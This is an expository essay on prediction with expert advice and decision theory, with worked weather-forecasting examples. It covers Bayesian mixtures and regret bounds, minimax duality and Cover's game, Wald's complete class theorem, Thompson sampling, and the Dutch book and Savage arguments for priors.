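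A prior can be useful even if it doesn't express a belief about what is true, but the choice of hypotheses still matters. If all three advisers are guessing, each hypothesis loses 0.92 nats a day on average, which is worse than announcing 0.5 every day. The forecaster can protect herself by moving 1% of the prior weight to the hypothesis "the chance of rain is always 0.5". Her total loss then exceeds that hypothesis's loss by at most 4.6 nats, however long she continues, and the allowances for the other hypotheses rise by only 0.01 nats.

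With unequal weights, the forecaster also no longer has to fix in advance how many past days her rules can use, as she did earlier. Suppose she turns each rule into a probability forecast by giving 0.8 to whatever it predicts. She puts half the weight on rules with no memory, a quarter on rules with one day of memory, an eighth on rules with two days, and so on, and divides each portion equally among its rules. Each of the 256 three-day rules then gets a weight of 1/4096 and an allowance of 8.3 nats. If she had committed to three-day rules, the allowance would have been 5.5 nats, so including every other memory length adds only 2.8 nats.

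Information theorists would describe the same allowance as the length of a message. An efficient code uses log₂(1/p) binary digits for something with probability p, so naming a hypothesis with prior 1/8 takes three digits. Balsubramani (2026), in *Adaptive Bayes exactly tracks information over intrinsic time*, therefore treats the prior as a decoder for the comparator class and assumes no law behind the data. A weather record can be sent in two parts, by first naming a hypothesis and then encoding the record using that hypothesis's probabilities. Kakade and colleagues compare the Bayesian mixture with such a message. For a finite or countable list of hypotheses, the mixture never needs more digits than the two-part message.

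This suggests a prior for a forecaster who has no favourites among the hypotheses. The hypotheses are computer programs that read the past record and print a probability for tomorrow, written in a language where no complete program is the beginning of another. Each program of n binary digits gets the weight 2^(−n), and the condition on the language keeps the weights from summing to more than 1. Ray Solomonoff proposed a weighting of this kind in the 1960s. The forecaster's regret against a program is at most 0.69 nats per digit, which is 69 nats for a 100-digit program and 693 for a 1,000-digit program. Announcing 0.5 every day for 1,000 days also loses 693 nats in total, so the guarantee against the longer program is worthless over that period. Over 100,000 days, the same bound averages 0.007 nats a day.

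Someone who thinks the world is probably simple can read these weights as a belief. For anyone else, they only set how fast the forecaster catches up with each program, which is quickly for short programs and slowly for long ones. The choice of programming language affects this speed only up to a constant, because a translator from one language to another has a fixed length. A more serious problem is that nobody can compute the full mixture, since no procedure can tell in general which programs will ever print anything. In practice, the forecaster would need to limit both the list of programs and their running time.

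### Infinite families

If the hypotheses form a continuum, each one may have prior probability zero, which would make its allowance infinite. The mixture can still do well because hypotheses close to the best one predict almost as well and together have positive prior probability.

Suppose a Bayesian forecaster gives equal weight to every hypothesis of the form "the chance of rain is q every day", for q between 0 and 1. The resulting mixture gives each record with k wet days out of T a probability of 1/(T + 1) divided by the number of such records. The best-fitting q gives all of those records the same probability, which is at most 1 divided by their number. The mixture's probability is therefore smaller by a factor of at most T + 1, so its regret is at most ln(T + 1), or 6.9 nats after 1,000 days. Growth of order ln T is typical of such families of hypotheses. In *Learning in Markets with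 Heterogeneous Agents*, Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025) observe this growth rate both for no-regret investors who maximize the logarithm of their wealth and for Bayesian investors with a continuum of hypotheses.

Kakade and colleagues extend the argument to hypotheses that are whole functions. In each round the learner sees an input, such as the date and the air pressure, and predicts an outcome. Each expert is a function f that turns inputs into numbers, which in turn fix the probabilities of the outcomes. The prior is a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions under which the values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. A formula called the kernel sets how closely the values at two inputs move together. On every sequence, and for every function f that is smooth enough by the kernel's standard,

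Bayesian log loss ≤ log loss of f + ½‖f‖² + ½ ln det(I + cK)

The penalty ½‖f‖² is the counterpart of ln(1/prior), and it rises as f becomes more irregular. K is the matrix of kernel values for all pairs of inputs that occurred, I is the identity matrix, and c is an upper bound on the curvature of the log loss, which is 1/4 for logistic regression with yes-or-no outcomes. The determinant term measures how much the learner had to find out at those inputs.

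For linear functions with d coefficients and inputs of length at most 1, the determinant term is at most (d/2) ln(1 + cT/d). With ten coefficients and 1,000 yes-or-no outcomes, the bound is 16 nats. For richer families, the term can grow in proportion to T, because an adversary can keep choosing inputs that the kernel treats as unrelated, so that nothing learned at one input helps at the next. The average regret goes to zero only when the kernel treats the inputs as related enough for the term to grow more slowly than T.

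For regression with Gaussian noise of known variance, Kakade and colleagues prove that the Bayesian's loss equals the smallest value of (log loss of f + ½‖f‖²) over all f, plus the determinant term with c equal to 1 over the noise variance. The Bayesian learner therefore cannot avoid the penalty for irregular functions. It follows that no other forecaster has a smaller worst-case regret, provided the comparison adds each function's penalty to its loss. Without the penalty, every forecaster's worst-case regret in this problem is infinite.

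### When the forecast has to become an act

These guarantees all apply to announced probabilities. Many decisions, such as whether to carry an umbrella, have no intermediate option. A Bayesian then chooses the act with the lowest expected loss, and the guarantee can disappear.

Suppose each outcome is a zero or a one. Two hypotheses start with equal weight. Under the first, each outcome is a one with probability 2/3, and under the second, each is a zero with probability 2/3. The forecaster must name the next outcome, loses 1 if she is wrong, and says "one" when the odds are even. The sequence is 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on.

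In the first round the odds are even, so she says "one" and is wrong. The weight on "mostly zeros" rises to 2/3, so the chance of a one is now (1/3 × 2/3) + (2/3 × 1/3) = 4/9. She says "zero" and is wrong again. That outcome restores the weights to one half each, and the cycle repeats. After 1,000 rounds she has made 1,000 errors. Always saying "one" or always saying "zero" would have produced 500, so her regret is 500, or T/2 in general. If she broke ties with a fair coin, she would still be wrong three times in four on average.

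Her probabilities, meanwhile, keep her well within the log-loss bound. She assigned each pair of outcomes a probability of 1/2 × 4/9 = 2/9, the same as under either hypothesis. Her log-loss regret is therefore zero after every even round. It is 0.29 after every odd one, compared with a bound of ln 2, or 0.69.

The fault therefore lies in how she chooses her act. A probability of 4/9 leaves her nearly indifferent, but her best act is the same as it would be at 0.01. Small changes in the probability around one half switch her from one act to the other, always a round too late. Follow-the-Leader fails in the same way, because with two mirror-image hypotheses the Bayes act is to predict the outcome that has been more common so far.

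Suppose she instead draws a hypothesis at random from her posterior and predicts the outcome it favours. Each observation doubles the weight of one hypothesis relative to the other, so she is running Hedge on right-or-wrong losses with η = ln 2, or 0.69. She errs with probability 1/2 in odd rounds and 2/3 in even ones. Her regret falls to 83, but it still grows in proportion to T because her weights change too much after each outcome. She can fix this by using the smaller learning rate from the general guarantee, which is 0.074 for two experts and 1,000 rounds. In Bayesian terms, she then treats each outcome as about a ninth of an observation.

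| Method on the alternating sequence, 1,000 rounds | Expected errors | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes act | 1,000 | 500 |
| Bayes act with the smaller learning rate | 1,000 | 500 |
| Random draw from the posterior | 583 | 83 |
| Random draw with the smaller learning rate | 509 | 9 |

Reducing the learning rate doesn't help without the random draw, since the same hypothesis still has the most weight. With both changes, her regret is at most 19 on any sequence of 1,000 outcomes.

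A Bayesian could fairly object that the forecaster does badly on this particular sequence because her hypotheses were poorly chosen, since anyone who looked at the record would soon suspect alternation. If she gives 1% of the weight to the hypothesis that each outcome differs from the last with chance 0.9, her Bayes act is wrong in rounds 1, 2, 4 and 6 and never again. But an adversary who knows the enlarged prior can compute her new acts and choose outcomes that contradict them. Randomizing protects her against sequences chosen with knowledge of her method, which a better prior does not do because it covers only the patterns she thought to include.

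### An exact account of the regret

The general proof for Hedge used inequalities, so it gave an upper limit on regret and no indication of how much regret there would be or why. An exact version takes only a few lines. Call an expert's fraction of the total weight its share. Let h be the average of the experts' losses in a round, weighted by share, which is the learner's expected loss. Let m be the mix loss,

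m = −(1/η) × ln(weighted average of e^(−η × loss))

Under log loss with η = 1, this is the Bayesian mixture's own loss. The update multiplies expert i's share by e^(−η × its loss) and divides it by that weighted average, so taking logarithms gives

h − (loss of i) = (h − m) + (1/η) × ln(new share of i / old share of i)

Summing over the rounds gives the regret against i. The logarithms collapse into one that compares the final share with the initial share.

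This form requires a constant learning rate, but many practical methods lower the rate over time. In *The concentration game*, Balsubramani (2026) proves an identity that expresses the regret as the sum of three terms. It holds for any learning rates chosen from past data, provided the learner recomputes the weights from the prior whenever the rate changes.

**Intrinsic-time loss** is the sum of h − m over all rounds. It comes from averaging over experts whose losses differ, so a round adds nothing if every expert with positive weight has the same loss. When η is small, a round adds roughly η/2 times the variance of the losses across the experts, weighted by share.

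**Drift** is the effect of changing the learning rate. It equals the mix loss that the learner accumulated minus the mix loss she would have accumulated by using the final rate from the start. It is zero if the rate is constant, and zero or negative if the rate never rises.

**Comparator information** measures how far the weights moved towards the comparator. For a single expert, it is ln(final share / initial share) divided by the last learning rate. The identity also holds when the comparator is a fixed blend of experts, with relative entropy, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, replacing the logarithm.

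The table below covers the earlier five-day run of Hedge, with Carla as the comparator and η = ln 2. The last column shows what we assumed in deriving the general bound.

| Term | Actual | General bound |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic-time loss | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Drift | 0 | 0 |
| Comparator information | 1.00 | 1.58 |
| Regret | 1.37 | 2.02 |

Most of the gap comes from Carla's final share, which was 2/3, while the bound allowed for a share of 1. The rest comes from Hoeffding's lemma, which assumes the largest possible spread of losses in every round. Balsubramani shows that these two sources account for all the slack in the classical bound.

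Under log loss, a Bayesian who announces the mixture loses m instead of h, so the intrinsic-time loss vanishes, and with η = 1 only ln(posterior/prior) remains. On the alternating sequence, by contrast, the posterior returns to the prior after every second round, so comparator information is zero and the random draws' entire regret of 83 is intrinsic-time loss. The identity applies to the average loss under the weights, not to the loss of the single act they favour, so it does not cover the Bayes act's regret of 500.

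De Rooij and colleagues had already developed parts of this account. They separated the total of h − m from the rest of the regret, and their AdaHedge method sets the learning rate based on that total as it grows. They also proved that when the learning rate falls over time, the accumulated mix loss is no larger than it would have been at the final rate, but they used only this inequality. Balsubramani keeps the exact difference, which is the drift, and the comparator's final share, which the usual proof discards.

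The result does not lower the worst-case regret, and the coin-toss argument that limits every learner still applies. Balsubramani calls the gain "conceptual" and says that no new algorithm comes with it. Its practical value is in showing why a particular run went well or badly. In one test, three ways of setting the learning rate ran on 1,275 days of prices for 25 stocks from the S&P 500, with the best single stock as comparator. Their final regrets were close, between 1.19 and 1.46. At a fixed rate about 94% of the account was comparator information, so nearly all the cost came from finding the best stock. In a method that adjusted the rate to each day's losses, drift made up about 36% of the account, a larger share than in either of the other two. The stocks' losses also differed little from day to day. The total spread, measured before multiplying by the learning rate, was 0.32, against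 a worst-case figure of about 159. (Any method that responds to the variance of the losses would capture most of that difference, as Balsubramani acknowledges.)

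## The worst-case learner as a Bayesian with a particular prior

A forecaster can minimize her worst-case regret without specifying a prior. Under mild conditions, though, the smallest regret she can guarantee equals the regret a Bayesian would expect under one particular prior. This prior is over whole weather records, whereas the earlier priors were over advisers.

### Minimax duality

Suppose the forecaster plays a game against an adversary over T days. She must first reveal her strategy, including the probabilities of her random draws. The adversary then chooses the weather record that maximizes her expected regret. The smallest worst-case expected regret she can achieve is the minimax regret.

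Suppose the adversary must go first and reveal the prior from which it will draw the record. The forecaster's best reply to that prior is to take the Bayes act every day. The adversary's best choice is the least-favourable prior, which maximizes the forecaster's expected regret given this reply.

The forecaster can't do worse by going second, because the average of her regret over records never exceeds its maximum. John von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that she can't do better either:

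minimax regret = largest Bayesian regret of the best learner, over all priors on records

Gravin, Peres and Sivan (2014) explain why the theorem applies in *Towards Optimal Algorithms for Prediction with Expert Advice*. With finitely many days and actions, each side has a finite (though huge) list of deterministic plans. A randomized strategy assigns probabilities to those plans, and expected regret is linear in each side's probabilities. They also note that an adversary gains nothing in this game by responding to the learner's past actions, so a prior over fixed records is enough.

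In *A Stochastic View of Optimal Regret through Minimax Duality*, Abernethy, Agarwal and colleagues (2009) prove the equality for a wider range of problems. The learner's options must form a compact convex set, and the possible events must form a compact set. The loss must be bounded, continuous and convex in the learner's choice, although convexity is unnecessary if she may randomize.

The proof starts with the last day. Once the earlier days are over, von Neumann's theorem applies to that day alone, so the adversary loses nothing by announcing a distribution for the last event before the learner chooses. The same argument then applies to the day before, and so on back to the first day. The adversary therefore announces a distribution every day, and each one may depend on everything that has happened so far. Together, these distributions make up one prior over records, in which the days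 can depend on each other in any way.

Most priors are far from least favourable. Suppose the comparators are "always say rain" and "always say dry", and a Bayesian is certain of the earlier record of 500 dry days followed by 500 wet ones. She makes no errors and each comparator makes 500, so her regret is −500. A prior that is bad for her has to make the weather hard to predict from day to day while still letting one of the comparators do well in hindsight, as fair coin tosses do.

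### Cover's game

The information theorist Thomas Cover solved the game with these two comparators in 1965. It is easiest to follow when T = 2.

Suppose a separate toss of a fair coin decides the weather on each of the two days. Whatever the forecaster does, she expects to make one error. The better of the two rules makes no errors if the days match and one if they differ, so it makes half an error on average. The Bayesian regret is therefore 1/2, so no strategy can guarantee a regret below 1/2.

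One strategy guarantees a regret of exactly that much. The forecaster tosses a fair coin to make her first prediction, then predicts that the second day will repeat the first day's weather. If the days match, she makes 0.5 errors in expectation and the better rule makes none. If they differ, she makes 1.5 in expectation and the better rule makes one. Her expected regret is 1/2 whatever the weather, so the minimax regret is 1/2 and modelling the weather as fair coin tosses gives a least-favourable prior.

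The calculation for any T is similar. If k of the T days are wet, the better rule makes T/2 − |k − T/2| errors. Since every forecaster expects T/2 errors when the weather is a fair coin, her expected regret is

average of |k − T/2|, where k is the number of heads in T fair tosses

For T = 100 this is 3.98, compared with Hedge's bound of 5.9. In *On Prediction of Individual Sequences* (1998), Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that the quantity is also the exact minimax regret, and they credit Cover with the approximation √(T/2π) for large T. They extend the result to every class of comparators that fix all their forecasts before the first day. The fair coin is least favourable for all these classes, and the minimax regret is T/2 minus the average number of errors that the best comparator makes on fair coin tosses.

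They also describe an optimal strategy, due to Chung. In Cover's game, the forecaster imagines each evening that a fair coin will decide every day after tomorrow. She calculates the probability that wet days will outnumber dry ones in the completed record, excluding tomorrow, and adds half the probability of a tie. She then says "rain" with the resulting probability.

If 30 of the first 50 days were wet, she says "rain" with probability 0.92. If 50 of the first 90 days were wet, she says "rain" for certain, because the nine days after tomorrow cannot overturn a lead of ten. Hedge with its recommended learning rate would output "rain" with probability 0.91 in both cases, since that probability depends only on the size of the lead.

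Cover's result applies beyond this game. A forecaster's errors always average T/2 over the 2^T possible records, and Cover asked how she can distribute them across those records (Rakhlin and Sridharan, 2016, *A Tutorial on Online Supervised Learning with Applications to Node Classification*). Suppose she sets a target number of errors for each record, and changing one day's weather never changes the target by more than 1. Then some strategy meets every target exactly if and only if the targets average T/2.

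In the game with T = 100, her target is the better rule's errors plus 3.98. If 30 days are wet, she expects 34 errors. If between 47 and 53 days are wet, as in about half of all possible records, she expects slightly more than the 50 errors she would make by tossing coins. Choosing a comparator class therefore means choosing which records to do well on, at the expense of the others. Rakhlin and Sridharan recommend expressing prior knowledge this way when a probability model would be hard to justify.

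### Why the prior does not determine the strategy

In Cover's game, a forecaster cannot find the minimax strategy just by adopting the least-favourable prior and maximizing expected utility. Under that prior a fair coin decides the weather, so every forecast is a Bayes act. The table shows expected regret on each of the four two-day records.

| Strategy | Wet, wet | Wet, dry | Dry, wet | Dry, dry | Average | Worst |
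|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin, then predict a repeat | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Toss a coin every evening | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Always say "rain" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |

All three strategies are equally good under the prior, but their worst cases are very different. Over 100 days, a Bayesian who holds the fair-coin prior and always says "rain" expects a regret of about 4, but her regret is 100 if no rain falls.

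So the least-favourable prior determines the value of the game but not the strategy that achieves it. No other prior determines that strategy either, because the minimax strategy has to randomize on the first evening and a Bayesian never gains by randomizing.

The forecaster's regret must also be the same on every record. In Cover's game, minimizing the worst-case regret ensures this. Every strategy has the same average regret over the records, so the maximum is smallest only when the regret on every record equals that average. In other games, the two requirements can call for different strategies. Balsubramani derives exponential weights as the strategy that makes a round's loss the same whichever way nature moves within a fixed budget, and notes that this strategy need not have the smallest worst case.

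With log loss, a prior over records does determine every forecast, because the learner minimizes expected log loss only by announcing its own probability. In the earlier example of ten forecasters, each certain of a different sequence, the least-favourable prior gives each sequence a probability of a tenth, and a Bayesian with that prior achieves the minimax regret of 2.30 nats.

Even when a least-favourable prior determines the strategy, it need not be what anyone believes about the world. Rakhlin and Sridharan stress that the coin tosses in Cover's strategy come from the minimax analysis and that nobody assumes the data are random. Someone who believed that fair coin tosses decided the weather would have no reason to keep weather records. In the 1950s, David Hagelbarger and Claude Shannon built machines at Bell Labs to play matching pennies, a game in which one player tries to predict the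 other's choice of heads or tails. By some accounts, the machines predicted untrained people correctly more than half the time. This was possible only because people's choices have patterns, which the fair-coin prior rules out.

### Wald's complete class theorem

Minimax duality connects one strategy to a prior. Wald proved a broader result that covers every rule worth considering.

In Wald's setting, the chooser doesn't know the state of the world but sees data whose probabilities depend on it. A decision rule gives an action, or a random choice among actions, for each possible set of data. The risk of a rule in a given state is its expected loss in that state. One rule dominates another if its risk is no higher in any state and is lower in at least one. A rule is admissible if no other rule dominates it. A class of rules is complete if every rule outside it is dominated by some rule inside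 it.

The simplest version of the theorem assumes finitely many states, so each rule's risks, one number per state, can be treated as a point in space. If the risks are bounded below and the set of all such points includes its lower boundary, then the Bayes rules form a complete class, and every admissible rule is Bayes for some prior. *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (Duanmu and Roy, 2016) also gives a partial converse, that any rule that is Bayes for a prior assigning every state positive probability is admissible.

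With two states, we can see the reason by plotting each rule as a point whose coordinates are its risks in the two states. The points form a convex set, because the chooser can randomize between rules. An admissible rule lies on the lower-left edge, where a straight line can touch the set without cutting through it. The slope of that line gives the ratio of the two prior probabilities, and the rule has the lowest average risk under that prior.

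Duanmu and Roy use an example with only one state to show why the boundary condition matters. The chooser names any number greater than 0 and at most 1, and loses that amount. Halving the number always reduces the loss, so no rule is admissible and none is Bayes.

Wald (1947), in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, stated a slightly weaker form of the result: for any rule outside the class of Bayes rules, some Bayes rule does at least as well in every state. Infinite problems need more careful conditions. *Towards Machine Wald* (2015) gives one set, which requires that the data-generating distributions have densities, the loss be convex in the decision, and the set of decisions be compact. Lucien Le Cam's version requires neither densities nor compactness and allows unbounded losses. Duanmu and Roy prove that if the states form a compact space and risks vary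 continuously with the state, a rule is Bayes exactly when no other rule beats it by some fixed margin in every state.

Without such conditions, an admissible rule may be only a limit of Bayes rules. Suppose a statistician estimates the mean of a normal distribution from one measurement, and her loss is the squared error. Using the measurement itself as the estimate is admissible. Bayes rules approach this rule as the prior spreads over a wider and wider range, but it is not the Bayes rule for any prior whose probabilities sum to 1. A limit of Bayes rules need not be admissible, however. Charles Stein showed that if the statistician estimates three or more means at once in the same way, another rule dominates hers. *Admissible predictive density estimation* (2008) shows that when the decision is a whole predictive distribution, every admissible rule is a limit of Bayes rules whose priors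 each put all their weight on finitely many points.

Roughly, then, every undominated rule is Bayes for some prior or is a limit of such rules. Whether this shows that a rational chooser must have a prior is disputed. An agent can't use the theorem to choose a prior, because the theorem starts from a rule and produces a prior to fit it. For example, if the earlier forecaster gives equal weight to the hypotheses "mostly ones" and "mostly zeros", she predicts whichever outcome has been more common. If she gives "mostly ones" a probability of 0.99, she keeps predicting a one until zeros lead by seven. Both rules are undominated, and the theorem provides no reason to prefer either.

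In Cover's game, the theorem doesn't rule out any strategy. If each weather record counts as a state, every strategy has the same average risk over the states, so no strategy can dominate another. Every strategy is therefore admissible, including "always say rain", and every strategy is Bayes for the same fair-coin prior. Scoring by regret instead of errors doesn't change this, because it subtracts the same number from every strategy's score on a given record. The choice of comparators therefore doesn't affect which strategies are admissible, only which one has the smallest worst-case regret.

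### Simulating the adversary

In Cover's game, the comparators' forecasts never change, but in the general problem with expert advice, the adversary can decide how well each expert does in every round. Gravin and colleagues found the minimax strategy for three experts. Their version of the game uses gains of 0 or 1 instead of losses, and it ends after each round with a small probability δ, so its expected length is 1/δ.

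They first show that the adversary can give every expert the same expected gain in each round, whatever has happened so far, without reducing the regret it can force. All learners then do equally well in expectation, and the regret is the expected gap between the top score and the average score at the end. While one expert is alone in the lead, the top score and the average score rise at the same expected rate. The gap grows only when experts are tied for the lead, since the top score then rises if any of them gains. The adversary therefore tries to produce as many ties for the lead as possible.

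With two experts, the adversary gives a point to one of them at random each round. With three, when δ is close to zero, it tosses a coin to decide whether the leader gains a point or the other two each gain one. The learner's best reply is to simulate this process from the current scores to the end of the game and follow whichever expert finishes with the most points. If the expected length is 1,000 rounds and the leader is 10 points ahead of the second expert and 20 ahead of the third, the learner follows the leader with probability 0.64, the second expert with probability 0.28 and the third with probability 0.09.

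Every learner has the same expected regret under the adversary's prior, so this simulation is again only one of many best replies to it. Gravin and colleagues prove that the simulation also has the smallest possible worst-case regret over all adversaries. Neither Hedge nor any mixture of versions of Hedge does.

With more experts, the least-favourable prior becomes harder to describe. For four, Gravin and colleagues found that the exact optimal adversary depends on the experts' scores and on δ. This prior is hard to interpret as an opinion about four advisers, because such an opinion would not normally change with the expected length of the game. They conjectured that, for any number of experts, a simple "comb" adversary approaches optimality as the games get longer. It ranks the experts by score and tosses a coin to decide whether the odd-ranked or the even-ranked ones gain.

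Calder and Drenska (2026), in *On prediction from expert advice with more than five experts*, finished refuting this conjecture. The comb is optimal for up to four experts. For five, the adversary should pair the first and third against the other three. They proved that for six or more, no fixed rule based only on the ranking is optimal for the adversary, so the best choice, which is still unknown, must also depend on the gaps between scores.

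The regret that the least-favourable prior forces is easier to find than the prior itself. In games with an expected length of 1,000 rounds, the minimax regret is about 11.2 for two experts, 14.9 for three, 17.6 for four and 19.4 for five. Calder and Drenska also show that with a very large number of experts, the regret guarantee for exponential weights is about 13% above the smallest possible. Knowing the exact least-favourable prior would therefore improve the guarantee only modestly.

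### Expected and excess regret

Terenin and Negrea (2025), in *An Adversarial Analysis of Thompson Sampling for Full-information Online Learning*, keep the idea of simulating the future but drop the requirement that the prior be exactly least favourable. The learner chooses any prior over the adversary's moves and does the following in each round:

1. She draws imaginary gains for every expert in all the remaining rounds, using her prior and what has happened so far.
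2. She adds them to the experts' actual totals.
3. She follows the expert with the highest sum.

This is a form of Thompson sampling, a Bayesian method better known from bandit problems. It chooses each option with the probability that it is the best. Early in the game, the imaginary gains are large compared with the differences between actual totals, so the learner chooses almost at random. Later, fewer rounds remain to simulate, and she follows the leader more closely.

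Terenin and Negrea split her regret into two parts:

regret on the actual sequence = prior regret + excess regret

Prior regret is the regret the learner would expect if the gains came from her prior. Excess regret is the difference between her actual regret and her prior regret, which arises because the gains do not come from that prior. It can be negative if the actual sequence is easier than the ones she simulated. A purely Bayesian guarantee covers only the prior regret, so a worst-case guarantee also needs a bound on the excess regret that holds for every sequence.

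Terenin and Negrea choose priors under which every expert has the same expected gain in each round, given the past. Every learner then has the same expected regret under the prior. If the adversary can choose the simulated gains, no learner can guarantee less regret than this. So if the excess regret is never more than a constant multiple of this amount, the learner's guarantee is within a constant factor of the best possible. She doesn't have to believe the prior, but gains drawn from it must be hard enough to predict and easy to simulate.

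For N experts, they draw the imaginary gains independently from a normal distribution with mean zero. When real gains vary over a range of 1 and the standard deviation is about 0.71, their inequalities limit each part to √(T ln N), for a total of

2√(T ln N)

Their paper states this total for gains between −1 and 1, but the inequalities support it only for a range half as wide. With 10 experts and 1,000 rounds, the total is 96, compared with 34 for Hedge, so the method offers no better guarantee when there are few experts.

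With this method, the learner never has to store a weight for each expert. She only needs to simulate gains and find the largest sum, which may be possible even with infinitely many experts. Terenin and Negrea apply the method to experts that correspond to the points between 0 and 1, where neighbouring experts have similar gains. If no gain is larger than β in size and gains change by at most λ per unit of distance, a learner who simulates them with a suitable Gaussian process has regret of at most a constant times β√(T ln(1 + λ)). The bound therefore grows slowly as the gains become steeper. Terenin and Negrea expect that no learner can improve on this rate, but they argue for this only informally.

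## Must a rational chooser have a prior?

A learner can simulate from a prior she does not believe. Many decision theorists think a rational chooser still has a prior of her own, even if she has never written it down, because her bets or preferences would reveal it. Wald's complete class theorem gives this view some support, but only by fitting a prior to a rule that has already been chosen. The two main arguments for the view start from what a rational person would be willing to do.

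### The Dutch book argument

A Dutch book is a set of bets on which one side loses money whatever happens. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed the argument independently in the 1920s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* sets out a version that runs roughly as follows:

1. A person's degree of belief in a claim is a number q, and she finds it acceptable either to buy or to sell, at price q, a ticket that pays 1 if the claim is true.
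2. If her numbers violate the axioms of probability, someone can combine such tickets into a Dutch book against her.
3. It is irrational to be open to a sure loss in this way.
4. So her degrees of belief ought to obey the axioms.

Step 2 is a theorem. Suppose her prices for tomorrow are 0.3 for rain, 0.2 for snow and 0.4 for "rain or snow", and that it can't do both. A bookmaker sells her the first two tickets for a total of 0.5 and buys the third from her for 0.4. If it rains or snows, she collects 1 and pays out 1. If it does neither, nobody pays. Either way she loses 0.1. A converse theorem from 1955 shows that no finite set of bets can guarantee a loss to someone whose prices obey the axioms.

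Step 1 needs the most defence. Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, compare the set-up to dividing a cake by letting one child cut and the other choose. She names a price, and the other side then decides whether she buys or sells. If she thinks rain has probability 0.25 but names 0.10, she may have to sell a ticket for 0.10 when she values it at 0.25. Pawitan and Lee list the assumptions behind this, including that she has an exact price in mind, that the stakes are small compared with her wealth, and that she is indifferent between buying and selling at that price.

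A regret minimizer rejects step 1. If she uses Hedge and says "rain" with probability 0.7, that number is the chance that her random draw comes up "rain". It is not a price at which she would trade tickets on rain, and she can decline both sides of the bet. However, she cannot use her 0.7 for any other decision. If a neighbour asks whether to pay to have his hay covered, a Bayesian can answer using the probability of rain she uses for everything else, while the regret minimizer has to set up a new problem with its own losses and comparators.

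Sometimes she cannot decline. Suppose she must announce a probability of rain every day and accept bets on either side. If she announces p for rain and 1 − p for a dry day, her prices obey the axioms, so on any one day she is as safe as a Bayesian. But philosophers have extended the argument to changes of belief over time, and here she can be exposed. Take the earlier forecaster with the hypotheses "mostly ones" and "mostly zeros", who treated each outcome as a ninth of an observation. If her weights are also her prices, a bookmaker who knows her method can do the following:

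1. He sells her a ticket that pays 1 if the second outcome is a one, and promises a refund if the first is a zero. Her fair price is 0.556.
2. He also sells her, for 0.025, a ticket that pays 0.05 if the first outcome is a one.
3. If the first outcome is a one, he buys back the first ticket. Because she learns slowly, her price has become 0.506.

She loses about 0.025 whatever happens. Slow learning also limited her regret to 19 on every sequence of 1,000 outcomes, so she has a reason to keep her method and refuse to treat the weights as prices.

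Step 3 can also be disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that she can always avoid the loss by refusing to bet, so the argument has to treat mere vulnerability to loss as a defect. The philosopher Alan Hájek adds that if the bookmaker took the opposite side of every bet, the same faulty prices would guarantee her a gain. He calls this a "Czech Book". To repair the argument, he assumes that people accept favourable bets as well as fair ones. Someone with coherent prices (prices that obey the axioms) then also accepts a sure gain when one is available, so incoherence has no compensating advantage.

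Mathematics is a harder case for the argument. The axioms require probability 1 for every logical truth. Someone who has no idea whether a difficult formula is a logical truth, and who assigns it probability 0.5 and bets accordingly, is open to a sure loss if it is one, even though 0.5 may be the most reasonable response to her evidence.

### Savage's theorem

Savage derived both probabilities and utilities from preferences, without starting from betting prices or assuming that money has a fixed value. Before him, as Pawitan and Lee explain, Ramsey and de Finetti had assumed utilities and derived probabilities, while John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had assumed probabilities and derived utilities. In Savage's framework, an act assigns a consequence to every state of the world, and the chooser's ranking of acts must satisfy seven axioms.

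| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| P1 | She can rank any two acts, and her ranking is transitive. |
| P2 | Her ranking of two acts depends only on the states in which they differ. |
| P3 | Her ranking of two consequences is the same whichever event they are attached to. |
| P4 | Which of two events she would rather bet on does not depend on the prize. |
| P5 | She strictly prefers some consequence to another. |
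| P6 | If she strictly prefers one act to another, she can divide the states into finitely many events so unlikely that changing either act on any one of them, to any given consequence, leaves the preference in place. |
| P7 | If she likes an act at least as much as every consequence that another act could have, she likes it at least as much as that other act. |

*Savage's subjective expected utility model* states that, when there are finitely many consequences, a chooser's preferences satisfy Savage's postulates P1 to P6 exactly when she ranks acts by expected utility, using some probability for each event and some utility for each consequence. The probabilities are unique, and so are the utilities once their zero and unit are chosen. Postulate P7 is needed only when there are infinitely many consequences.

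The probabilities come from her choices between bets. If she would rather win a prize on rain than on snow, she treats rain as more probable, and P4 ensures that this preference doesn't change with the prize. P6 turns these comparisons into numbers. Suppose she regards the eight possible results of three coin tosses as equally likely. If she would rather bet on rain than on any five of them, but would rather bet on any six than on rain, her probability of rain is between 5/8 and 6/8. More tosses narrow the range.

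P2, the sure-thing principle, is the most controversial axiom. Pawitan and Lee illustrate it with a race between three horses. If someone prefers a bet that pays 100 dollars if horse A wins to one that pays 100 dollars if horse B wins, she should keep that preference when both bets also pay 100 dollars if horse C wins, because the extra payment is the same for both.

The theorem shows that someone who satisfies the axioms chooses as if she had a prior, but not that this prior represents her beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* acknowledges that her preferences might be unconnected to her actual beliefs, though it considers a connection the best explanation of her preferences. The theorem also doesn't favour any particular prior, so someone who is almost certain of something absurd can satisfy every axiom.

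A no-regret learner gives up P1's requirement of a complete ranking. Having no regret is a property of a whole strategy over the long run, so it doesn't rank the options in any single choice, such as tonight's possible forecasts. Savage's one-shot minimax regret rule does rank them, but its ranking of two acts can depend on which other acts are available. His axioms rule this out because they concern a single ranking of all acts.

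### How an unchosen option can reverse a choice

Suppose there are two states and two options. A pays 10 in the first state and 0 in the second, and B pays 5 and 6. A chooser who follows minimax regret picks B. Now add a third option, C, which pays 17 and −5.

| Option | Payoffs | Largest regret, A and B only | Largest regret with C added |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 0 | 6 | 7 |
| B | 5, 6 | 5 | 12 |
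| C | 17, −5 | | 11 |

The rule now picks A. C raises the best payoff in the first state from 10 to 17, so A's regret there rises from 0 to 7 and B's from 5 to 12. Oddly, the rule would reject A if either B or C were the only alternative, yet it chooses A from all three.

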